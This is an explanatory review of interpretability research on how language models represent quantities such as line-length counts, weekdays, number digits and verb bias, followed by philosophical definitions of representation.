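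Haiku must then compare the number of characters left with the length of the next word. About 90 per cent of the way through the model, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions. One can picture them as the axes of a graph, with "tin" at (8, 4), because eight characters are left and it needs four, and "aluminum" at (8, 9). A word fits if the first number is at least as large as the second, so a straight line can separate the words that fit from those that don't. In the activations, which have more dimensions, a plane separates them.

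Suppose the number of characters left on the line and the number the next word needs both shifted the activation in the same direction. Then eight characters left and a word that needs four would produce the same activation as four characters left and a word that needs eight, even though the word fits only in the first case.

The researchers derived a plane from average activations and used it to predict line breaks in real text, with an AUC of 0.91. This means that, given a random place with a break and a random place without one, the plane ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku expects the wrong next word.

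Like a probe, the plane shows that a simple computation could make the decision from these activations. The graph of features for the aluminum prompt is better evidence that Haiku does something similar. The most influential feature in the graph is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two largest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching line boundary. Other features make a break less likely when the next word only just fits. The researchers accept that the plane doesn't fully explain the decision, since many words consist of several tokens.

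### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku depends on the curve, the researchers removed the curve's main directions from the activations in one early layer. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

They then changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt. On the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they changed only the six directions of the curve. Substituting different values for the number of characters left in the line also changed the prediction.

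These interventions show that later computation uses the curve. But as with the patches in the addition studies, the results would be the same if that computation sorted counts into categories. The evidence that the model compares quantities comes more from the boundary heads' weights, where a single transformation aligns counts across the whole range with slightly larger line widths.

The researchers also used their account to construct what they call visual illusions. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@". These characters mark positions in *git diffs*, which list changes to program code, and a line count might sensibly start there. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one.

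They tried 180 pairs of characters to see whether any odd insertion would do this. Most moderately reduced the probability of a line break but left it as the top prediction. A few, mostly pairs that occur in code, had a much larger effect, and many of these also diverted the heads' attention. The illusion even worked when they explicitly asked Haiku to compare two lengths. This is good evidence for which tokens the heads count from, but it doesn't show how the model encodes the count, since a model with a separate label for each count could make the same mistake.

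### Ten features or one curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* argues that the ten features and the curve are "dual" descriptions of the same object. The curve rebuilt from the features closely matches the original, except for slight kinks near the features.

The operations also have two descriptions. In one, a boundary head rotates one curve to match another; in the other, it follows a table of how strongly each count feature matches each width feature. With ten features of each kind, the table would have 100 entries. The rotation replaces them with a single rule, which someone reading the table entry by entry could easily miss. The researchers call the extra complexity of the discrete description a "complexity tax".

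The researchers needed the features to find the curve. They had started with probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they did not know that the model keeps the current count separate from the line width. They also drew the curve by sorting the activations by count, which requires already knowing which quantity to look for.

The two descriptions are not fully interchangeable. The team found similar features in dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests that the ten ranges are not an arbitrary way to divide the curve. But some features split further. Three respond to about the same range of counts, though one responds more strongly at long line widths and another near the end of the line. These features therefore carry information about line width that a curve of counts leaves out.

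*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* finds that features often describe curves less neatly than these ten do, so one can't rely on finding such a family. Sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for extracting features, can in principle represent a curve either with a few features that are active everywhere and serve as shared axes, or with many features that each cover one stretch. The paper finds that in practice they mix the two, dividing some stretches more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant features.

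### Compared first, thresholded later

By the use criterion, whether Haiku encodes a variable or a property depends on the stage of the computation, even though the final result is a yes or a no and might seem to require only the property "the next word doesn't fit".

The boundary heads apply the same rotation whatever the count and the line width are, so both are variables for these heads. The number of characters left is a variable too. With eight left, "tin" fits and "aluminum" doesn't, so a fixed category such as "fewer than ten left" would not be enough to tell whether the next word fits. The cut-off has to rise by one character for each extra character in the next word. Only the result of comparing the characters left with the next word's length is a property.

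A different model could have the same curve but use it as a property. If every line it saw were 80 characters wide and every word had the same length, it would only need to detect when the count passed a fixed number to know when to break the line. That method would fail on text with a different width, whereas Haiku adapted to every width the researchers tried.

As with the neurons in the Pizza algorithm, individual boundary heads look more like categories than the heads do together. A single head responds most at one distance from the end of the line, so one could call it a detector for "about ten characters left". Several heads together estimate this distance, and the estimate changes in an orderly way with each character. Whether this second description, in terms of categories, is a problem for the use criterion is a separate question.

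### What open models add

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 documents to 150 characters and tested several model families. Google's Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9 per cent of the line breaks, while the GPT-2 models predicted only 12 to 20 per cent. Larger models were not always more accurate, as Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, more than three times as many as the larger GPT-2-XL.

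In the better models, the counts also lay along orderly curves. In Llama-3.1-8B, three directions accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the averages, and some features responded to limited ranges of counts, as in Haiku. A linear probe was less accurate than in Haiku, with an $R^2$ of 0.79 at best. The T-Tech study, named after both authors' employer, describes its probing as correlational. It did not look for boundary heads, so it supports the finding about the curve's shape but not the account of how Haiku uses the curve.

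The study also gives a reason to be cautious about the word "helix". In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character line length the researchers chose. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the range to 300 characters in the same model and found no second turn in the three directions they examined. The counts may therefore lie along one long bend rather than winding around repeatedly.

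Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, examined how a model compares its current position with a target length. They identified three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of the target length remains, for example when the model writes a sentence of exactly ten words. They then gave the model random strings of equal length, so that it could predict where the next string should end. The keys for a string's length and the queries for the current position lay on two similar curves. In two of the three heads, the query at a given position best matched the key for a length roughly equal to that position. In the third, the match was slightly offset.

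They also tested the lengths by patching. In a prompt with two strings of 30 to 50 characters, they replaced the activations at the end of each string with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length. This shows that the model uses the stored length, but doesn't isolate the rotation. Gurnee and Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study, so the replication isn't fully independent.

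The same heads were active near the ends of DNA sequences, embedded tweets and table cells. Dunefsky and colleagues also found that lengths in different kinds of prompt correspond at a nearly constant ratio, even when length is measured in words in one prompt and in characters in another. A code for quantity would explain this more simply than separate labels for each task.

Todd and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its curve to break lines. They measured how many characters too early the model first predicted a break, allowing for the length of the next word. For lines 150 characters wide, this error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters when they removed the three directions in which the average activations vary most. Removing three random directions had little or no effect.

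They also defined a cleaner helix, using probes for the count and for its sine and cosine. A probe can read the count from these three directions too, but removing them had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. The model must have been able to get most of the information it needed from elsewhere.

Training the model to make this helix more regular improved its line breaks, even though the training never rewarded correct ones. The average error over all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But training a single direction to match the count worked almost as well, with an error of 7.9. When the researchers copied only the improved helix from the retrained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit must have come from changes outside the helix.

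## Testing whether a visible shape is used: weekdays, number embeddings and verb bias

Todd and colleagues could read the character count from the cleaner helix they defined, but removing that helix hardly affected Llama's line breaks. A model can therefore contain a readable shape without depending on it. Researchers have tested in different ways, and not always successfully, whether models use circles of weekdays, periodic patterns in number embeddings and verbs' graded preferences.

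### Calendar sums

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and found weekdays and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then tested three models on questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There were 49 weekday questions, one for each pairing of a starting day with a delay of one to seven days, and 144 month questions.

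| Model | Weekdays right | Months right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Random guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles too, but it does no better than guessing. Having the circle is clearly not enough to calculate with it.

The two better models make different kinds of errors. Of Mistral's 37 wrong answers, 30 were exactly one day or one month too early. A rotation that stops slightly short would cause this, but so would any other slip in counting. All 20 of Llama's wrong weekday answers were Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, which looks more like a default answer than a faulty calculation.

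To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe that maps the activation for each day to one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle. They could then replace Monday with Thursday by moving the activation to Thursday's point. They set the rest of the activation to its average over the questions, so that no other information about Monday in it could affect the answer.

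In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer's logit almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

The circle from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as the one from the probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit ended up 2.01 above the old answer's, compared with 2.58 for the probe's circle. This is useful evidence because the autoencoder learned its features from general text, not from calendar sums.

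A position on the circle is therefore enough to determine which day later layers use as the one in the question. As with the number helix, though, the patch can't distinguish a rotation from a lookup table, because both would respond to it equally well.

### Points that belong to no day

In a further experiment, Engels and colleagues tested positions other than those of the seven days. At layer 5 of Mistral, they placed the activation at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre and recorded which weekday had the highest logit each time. They concluded that the angle encodes the day.

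But the top answer alone doesn't show whether the model uses a lookup or a rotation. As with the twelve-hour clock, the model has to round its result, here to a whole day, so its answer switches abruptly in both cases.

Recording probabilities instead of the top answer helps, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the question is "two days from Monday" and the activation moves gradually from Monday's point to Tuesday's. A rotating reader rotates the activation and scores each day by the cosine of its angle to the result. A language model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the probabilities depend on how large the scores are. The table compares only Thursday and Wednesday when the model multiplies the cosines by 10 or by 100 before exponentiating.

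| Distance moved from Monday to Tuesday | Top answer | Probability of Thursday (× 10) | Probability of Thursday (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wednesday | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | Wednesday | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | Wednesday | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | tie | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Thursday | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | Thursday | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The reader is the same in both columns, but its output in the last one looks like that of a lookup table. A lookup table could also be mistaken for a rotation, because if it blended its two nearest entries, its output would change gradually without anything being rotated. Separating these cases requires measuring the response before the output layer, or using a prompt that doesn't force the model to name a weekday.

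### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, recorded how probability moves between the days of the week. They worked at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. For each day, they averaged the activations from all the questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

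A path from Monday to Thursday can follow this curve, past Tuesday and Wednesday, or run straight across the middle. The researchers placed 50 points along each type of path, patched them in one at a time and averaged the results over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between non-adjacent days, and tokens unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single day.

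To measure the difference, they fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer, then added up how far the outputs along each route were from that curve. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when they followed the activation curve and 0.93 when they took the straight line. Months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages gave similar results, and on average the total was 2.8 times as high for the straight line.

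They also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would make it follow its own curve. For weekdays, the path they found through the activations matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

These results show that the layers after layer 28 respond in an orderly way to movement along the curve. However, the curve represents the answer, not the day in the question, and the model has almost finished its computation by that layer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly and leave intermediate quantities to later work. Their standard for a natural output is also partly interpolated, because the output curve between two days represents a mixture that they calculated from the seven averages.

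Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering in the same model at layer 2, before most of the processing. Equal steps around the ring now changed the output only a little near each weekday and much more between weekdays. This happened even with the calendar questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

For their main experiment, they avoided the forced choice by using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They steered at the word "Monday" and recorded the model's predictions at the full stop. The seven weekday tokens together had only 2.1 per cent of the probability there, compared with 73.9 per cent in the calendar questions. When they excluded the weekday tokens and their abbreviations, the steps shrank but did not disappear.

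The steps also appeared in the residual stream and became more pronounced from layer to layer, so the output layer alone can't explain them. The researchers measured how strongly small changes at layer 2, in any direction, affect layer 28. The effect was weakest near the seven weekdays. The regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the ring like spokes, with higher sensitivity between them.

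The steps show that a value between two weekdays mostly disappears before later layers can calculate with it. That isn't enough to conclude that Llama uses a lookup table for calendar sums, because the middle layers could first pull such a value towards the nearest weekday and a later layer could then rotate the result.

### What could lie between two days

If points between Monday and Tuesday are meaningful, some ordinary text should produce them, and text that mentions the time of day might do so. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early phrase lay nearer to Sunday and the late phrase nearer to Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented continuous time.

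Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama with 22 different clock times, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

They then tested whether the shifts affect the model's predictions. After "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day and checked which hour the model predicted. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). An equally large change along a direction outside the weekday plane that distinguishes early from late moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So Llama's later layers do use a representation of the time of day, but not the one in the weekday plane.

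Points between two days do not appear to represent uncertainty about which day is meant. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one of the two spokes. When a sentence gave both days equal weight, the activations moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre and hardly changed their angle.

Ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps between the weekdays either. The researchers collected almost 50,000 short excerpts that ended in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift left seven separate clusters.

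"Weekend" and "winter" may be exceptions. In the circles that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral using autoencoders, "weekend" has a region between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January. A useful test would check whether later layers treat these words as values halfway between their neighbours or as extra labels.

### A sum that goes past the calendar

*Arithmetic in the Wild* helps explain why a model could need the weekday circle without rotating it. Llama-3.1-8B converts months and weekdays to plain numbers and adds those. The paper also reports a circle for the starting day at the word that names it, but researchers could not reliably find one for the answer at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25. The model combines the day with the delay earlier, at layer 18. Engels and colleagues likewise found a circle for the answer at layer 25 in Mistral.

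The circle is thus present in both the calculation's input (the starting day) and its output (the answer). This is consistent with the successful patches by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day before the model did the addition.

Patching sums from months questions into addition prompts gives stronger evidence that layer 18 encodes a number. Two months questions can both have the answer March, one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, but the model gave different numbers after the two patches. If layer 18 recorded only that the answer was March, both patches should have given the same result.

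The method found correct sums even when Llama's final answer was wrong. Llama answers incorrectly when asked which month comes twenty months after October, but the patched activation often produced 30, the sum of 20 and October's number, 10. Across such failures, 63 per cent of the interventions produced the correct sum.

The reverse patch also works. An activation from "6 + 8 =" can make the model answer a question about months with "February". Later layers therefore convert the sum to a month in the same way whether it came from a calendar question or ordinary addition.

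These patches show that Llama computes the sum as an intermediate result, distinguishing 3 from 15 before it converts both to March. A separate experiment is needed to test whether Llama would treat a point between two sums, such as 14 and 15, as a number between them, such as 14.5.

### An output that can show the in-between value

A network doesn't always have to choose between words. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video game in which a car has to build up enough speed to leave a valley. The car's position varies continuously, and the network can show any position in the picture it produces.

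The researchers averaged the activations for each position of the car and fitted a curve through the averages. When they moved along this curve in 20 steps, the predicted frames showed the car travelling smoothly up the hill. When they moved in a straight line between the same endpoints, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination.

This is better evidence for a variable than any of the weekday experiments, because the positions between the endpoints occur in normal use and the network responds to them by producing a picture of the car in between. The pictures are more convincing than the statistics, because the researchers calculated the network's "output" probabilities for position from distances between activations instead of from the frames.

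### Number embeddings: a peak without separate classes

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, asked how much one can infer from a periodic pattern alone. They studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each a single token in their models. They used a Fourier transform to look for waves in these embeddings, as in the study of modular addition.

All the systems they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, including transformers, LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward) and word vectors such as GloVe, which come from counts of the words that occur near one another. The peaks appeared even without a model, in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, which would make these counts periodic.

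The researchers then trained linear probes to recover $n$ modulo $T$, the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$. For $T = 10$ this is the last digit. They reported *Cohen's kappa*, which measures accuracy above chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}.$$

Scores are percentages, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The three networks below each had about 300 million parameters and were trained on the same ten billion tokens.

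| Source of the embeddings | Kappa at T = 2 | Kappa at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Raw token frequencies | chance | chance |

A kappa of 85 at $T = 10$ means the probe got 86.5 per cent of the last digits right. The probe for the LSTM did no better than guessing, although the LSTM's waves at period 10 were stronger than the transformer's.

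To explain how this can happen, Fu and colleagues constructed embeddings that consist of a single number. They wrote each $n$ as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ counts how many whole times $T$ goes into $n$, and set

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm.$$

Here $A$ determines how far apart the remainders are, and $B$ spreads out the numbers that share a remainder. If $T = 2$, $A = 1$ and the numbers run from 0 to 7, then 5 has $r = 1$ and $m = 2$, so its embedding is $1 + 2B$. A linear probe can only choose a threshold and call everything on one side even and everything on the other odd.

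| B | Even numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 | Odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 | Best score with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 5 of 8 |

The average odd number lies exactly 1 above the average even number in every row, and the strength of the period-2 wave depends only on this difference, so it is also constant. At $B = 1$ this wave is still more than three times as strong as the neighbouring wave, and a plot would show a clear peak. Yet the classes overlap so much that the probe gets only one more number right than it would by guessing. With all the numbers from 0 to 999, its best score would be 501 out of 1,000.

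The LSTM has a similar problem in many dimensions. Its average embedding differs from one last digit to another, but embeddings of numbers with the same last digit also vary a lot along the same directions.

The results depend on the training data as well as the type of network. One experiment replaced each number in a transformer's training text with a random one, without changing how often each number appeared overall. The peaks remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. So the frequencies alone can produce the peaks, but the separate classes depend on the contexts in which numbers appear.

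Fu and colleagues include the 2023 study of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues among those that inferred too much from Fourier peaks. Fu and colleagues are right about peaks alone, but Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies and measured the loss.

### From a good probe to evidence of use

The probe's score of 85 shows that a later layer could read most last digits from the transformer's embeddings with a simple linear calculation, but not that any layer does so. A failed linear probe also doesn't prove that no later layer uses the information. In the row for $B = 2$, the embedding is the number itself, so it determines whether the number is odd or even. No single threshold can extract this, but a later MLP layer, which isn't linear, could still compute it.

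An intervention would help in both cases. One could choose a task that the model can do and that depends on the last digit, such as continuing "345, 346, 347", and then change the embedding of 347 only in the directions the probe uses, until the probe classifies it as ending in 8. If later layers use those directions, the model's next number should tend to change from 348 to 349. An equally large change in a random direction should not have this effect.

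The same experiment on the LSTM could use the average difference between its representations of numbers ending in 7 and those ending in 8. If the LSTM's predictions changed as expected, the probe's failure would more likely reflect the probe's limits than missing information in the network. Testing for a variable would also require moving the last digit gradually, as proposed earlier for the number helix in addition.

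### Editing a verb's preference

English speakers commonly describe giving either with two objects, as in "I gave her a book", or with a preposition, as in "I gave a book to her". Verbs differ in how strongly they favour one structure over the other, a graded preference that linguists call *verb bias*. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) tested whether language models use verb bias.

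They relied on *structural priming*, the tendency to repeat a sentence structure that one has just encountered. They gave Llama-2-13B several sentences with the same verb and the same structure and recorded the activation at the verb of the last one. The average over ten such prompts is a *steering vector*. They then added it to the activation at the verb of a new sentence that had no preceding context, and compared the probabilities of the two structures:

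$$\text{preference}=\frac{p(\text{preposition})}{p(\text{preposition})+p(\text{two objects})}.$$

With vectors from layer 15 onwards, every verb showed priming in the expected direction. Vectors from layer 10 did not work reliably. The experiments covered 22 verbs, with 50 vectors for each combination of verb and structure, or 2,200 in total. Two smaller Llama 3 models gave similar results.

To locate verb bias, the researchers reduced each vector to its 50 main components and fitted a regression that predicts the verb's bias from them. They measured the bias as the model's own average preference for the preposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regression gives a direction $\beta$ along which the predicted bias changes. To move the prediction from $\hat y$ to a chosen value $y^*$ with the smallest possible change to the components $z$, one computes

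$$z'=z+\frac{y^*-\hat y}{|\beta|^2}\,\beta.$$

For example, let $\beta = (3, 4)$ and $z = (1, 0)$, so the prediction is 3. To raise it to 8, we add $\tfrac{5}{25}(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8)$ to $z$. The new point is $(1.6, 0.8)$, and its prediction is $3 \times 1.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 8$. The calculation for verb bias is the same, except that it uses a transformed scale that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

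The researchers edited the vectors in several ways and plotted the model's preference for the preposition against each verb's original bias.

| Edit to the vector | Preference for the preposition, as the verb's original bias rises |
|---|---|
| None | Rises |
| Change every bias $b$ to $1-b$ | Falls |
| Set every bias to 0 | Stays about level |
| Set every bias to 1 | Stays about level |

This is good evidence that later layers use the direction. Reversing the biases reverses the relation between verb and output, and giving all the verbs the same bias nearly removes it. If some other difference between the verbs had been responsible, the edit should have left more of the relation intact.

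What the direction represents is less certain. The vectors come from the position where the model is about to choose a structure, so the direction could encode either a property of the verb or how likely a preposition is to come next. Both explanations predict the results in the table.

The sloping lines don't quite establish a graded response either. Later computation that only sorted verbs into two groups could also produce a slope across 22 verbs. A more informative test would set the bias of a single vector to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and check whether the output changes gradually. The editing method makes this easy.

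### An error signal that can be read and edited

People show more priming when the combination of verb and structure is surprising. Earlier work suggests that language models do too, as if they adjusted their predictions in proportion to an error. Zhou and colleagues looked for this error signal in the steering vectors.

A simple version of the error would be $s - b$, where $s$ is 1 for a preposition and 0 for two objects, and $b$ is the verb's bias towards the preposition. If $b$ is 0.2, a sentence with a preposition gives an error of 0.8. If $b$ is 0.9, the error is only 0.1. The less expected sentence should therefore increase the preference for prepositions more.

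With unedited vectors, the model's preference for the preposition rose with the verb's bias, whereas an error-driven update should have made it fall. Zhou and colleagues report that the vectors contain information about the error, and that editing this information changes the output gradually. But because the unedited vectors didn't produce the expected fall, the researchers conclude that the model doesn't use the error signal to choose a structure.

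Editing the error can change the output even if later layers don't use the error itself. Under the simple definition above, the error is the difference between structure and bias, so a linear probe that can read $s$ and $b$ can also read $s - b$, even if the network never computed an error. Editing the error also changes $s$, $b$ or both, and later layers may be responding to that.

A successful edit therefore has to be compared with the model's normal behaviour. For verb bias, natural differences between verbs and artificial changes affect the output in the same direction, whereas artificial changes to the error signal have an effect that natural differences do not.

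### What each test can establish

| Successful result | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A peak at period $T$ | Embeddings differ on average between remainders | Whether one can tell individual numbers apart |
| A linear probe | A later layer could read the information easily | Whether any layer reads it |
| An edit with the expected effect | Later layers respond to the change | Whether they normally rely on it, and whether they treat it as a quantity or a category |
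| An in-between value with an in-between effect | Later layers respond gradually between known values | Which operation they perform, and whether such values occur naturally |

The last result is the most direct evidence for a variable, but its strength depends on the controls. The moving car example meets the main conditions because positions between the endpoints occur naturally and the output can show them. The smooth weekday results at layer 28 don't meet them, since ordinary text rarely produces activations between the days and the steps return when the steering starts earlier.

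A negative result at any stage is harder to interpret. A linear probe can miss information that a later layer extracts nonlinearly. An edit can fail because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere. A test with an in-between value can fail because an earlier layer has moved that value to the nearest familiar point. A quantity that takes only whole-number values can still be a variable if one rule covers them all, as in modular addition, so a model that cannot use 14.5 may still be adding 6 and 8.

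## Definitions of representation by geometry, by information and by use

Whether a network that adds 6 and 8 represents the result as a quantity depends partly on what "represents" means. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that machine-learning researchers apply the word to almost anything on the causal path from a network's input to its output. Other definitions are stricter. Some interpretability researchers define features by how activations are arranged, while many philosophers also ask what the system does with an internal state.

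### Shapes that do not come apart

When Engels and colleagues searched for circles of weekdays, they had to distinguish a truly two-dimensional feature from two separate features that merely appear on the same plot. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point to each input in some set, such as a point on a circle to each day of the week. A feature is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift its axes so that the coordinates split into two groups, $a$ and $b$, in either of these ways:

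- The groups are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places are an example.
- The points divide into two sets, and $b$ is zero throughout one of them. Breeds of dog would split like this if each breed had its own axis and only one axis were active at a time.

If no rotation and shift produces such a split, the feature is *irreducible*.

A circle doesn't split into independent coordinates, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. To test for the other kind of split, the researchers look for the line with the largest share of the points very close to it. If seven points are evenly spaced around a circle, no line is that close to more than two of them, or 29 per cent. If each day of the week had its own axis instead, six of the seven days, or 86 per cent, would have a value of zero on Monday's axis.

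This definition is attractive because it requires only the activations. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 features with these two measures, and the clusters for weekdays, months and years all ranked in the top 30. GPT-2 does no better than chance on calendar arithmetic, so researchers who started from that task would have had no reason to look for the circles.

However, the definition can't distinguish an angle from seven labels arranged in a ring, because it depends only on where the points lie and how often each one occurs. It doesn't require any values between the days. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it is "purely statistical and not intervention based", and their evidence that models use the circles comes from the patching experiments.

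Chris Olah responded to their work in a note that Adam Jermyn edited for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He proposes calling a representation linear if its features combine by addition and each feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. A feature with several dimensions can meet both conditions, but the conditions restrict its shape. Each point on the feature's manifold lies on a ray from zero, and moving along the ray changes only the intensity, so the meaning can change only with direction. If the days of the week were represented on a circle, for instance, the angle would give the day and the distance from the centre would give the intensity.

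Olah describes such a manifold as something like a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, in which each ray has one meaning. A researcher who looks only for "is Tuesday" will find a single direction, even if the model represents the days of the week as a circle. On this view, the same activations can supply both a property and a variable. Olah suggests that continuity would make it natural to treat the circle as one feature instead of a collection. Placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence that a model's circle is continuous. In Llama, as we saw, clock times hardly moved the activation around the ring. Olah is not confident that any of these definitions will last.

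A geometric definition also gives stable answers. Suppose developers retrain only the last few layers of a model, and these layers learn to rotate a circle they had previously used as a lookup table. No activation in the early layers has changed, so it seems odd to say that the early layers now represent something different. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a similar idea in philosophy, structural theories, which require a representation to mirror the structure of what it represents, as a map does.

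### Information is not enough

Another tradition starts from information. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke makes fire more likely. Yetman measures this by *mutual information*,

$$I(X,Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows $Y$. The philosopher Fred Dretske set a much higher standard in 1981. For him, a state carries the information that something is the case only if, given the state and certain background conditions, its probability is 1.

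We can't determine from information alone whether a network encodes a variable. If all twelve hours are equally likely, the activation in the twelve-hour clock carries $\log_2 12$, or about 3.58, bits of information about the hour. It carries just as much if we shuffle the hours around the circle, although a quarter turn then no longer adds three hours. Mutual information depends on whether the activations for different hours can be told apart, not on how they are arranged or what later computation reads them.

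Information is also too common to be the same thing as representation. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but nobody would say it represents the ink. Mutual information is also symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske later argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes, and the designer connects it to the heating because its bending indicates the temperature. In an animal, learning can replace the designer, so that a state that already indicates something comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Training a network looks similar, since it strengthens a connection from an activation to a later layer when doing so reduces errors.

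Ruth Millikan's theory puts more weight on the *consumer*, the part of a system or the other animal that responds to a representation. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. The splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms, because taking cover helps the beavers only when there is danger. Its meaning therefore depends on what has to be true for its consumers' response to work. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives language models the kind of selection history that theories like Millikan's require.

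Nicholas Shea combines the two ideas by defining representations as internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world and take part in algorithms, in the service of some task. The relation can be a correlation, as between smoke and fire, or a correspondence, as between a map and a city. Shea holds that a system exploits a correspondence only if its processing is sensitive to the relations between the internal states. The difference between the clock's two readers is similar, since only reader A depends on 2 lying next to 3.

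### Conditions for neural networks

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into conditions that one can test on a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, for a particular task, if it meets three conditions:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform the task.
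- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Suppose a model has to choose the verb after "The keys to the cabinet". If a probe can tell from the activations whether the subject is plural, that is evidence that they carry information about the subject's number. If editing the activations along the probe's direction changes "are" to "is", there is also evidence that the model uses this information. The activations would misrepresent the subject if the word "cabinet" put them into their usual state for a singular subject and the model wrote "is".

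Yetman's definition has four conditions. The state must carry information about a feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. On Yetman's account, a state can have an effect without the system exploiting the information it carries. For example, someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map is using the map, but not its information about the streets.

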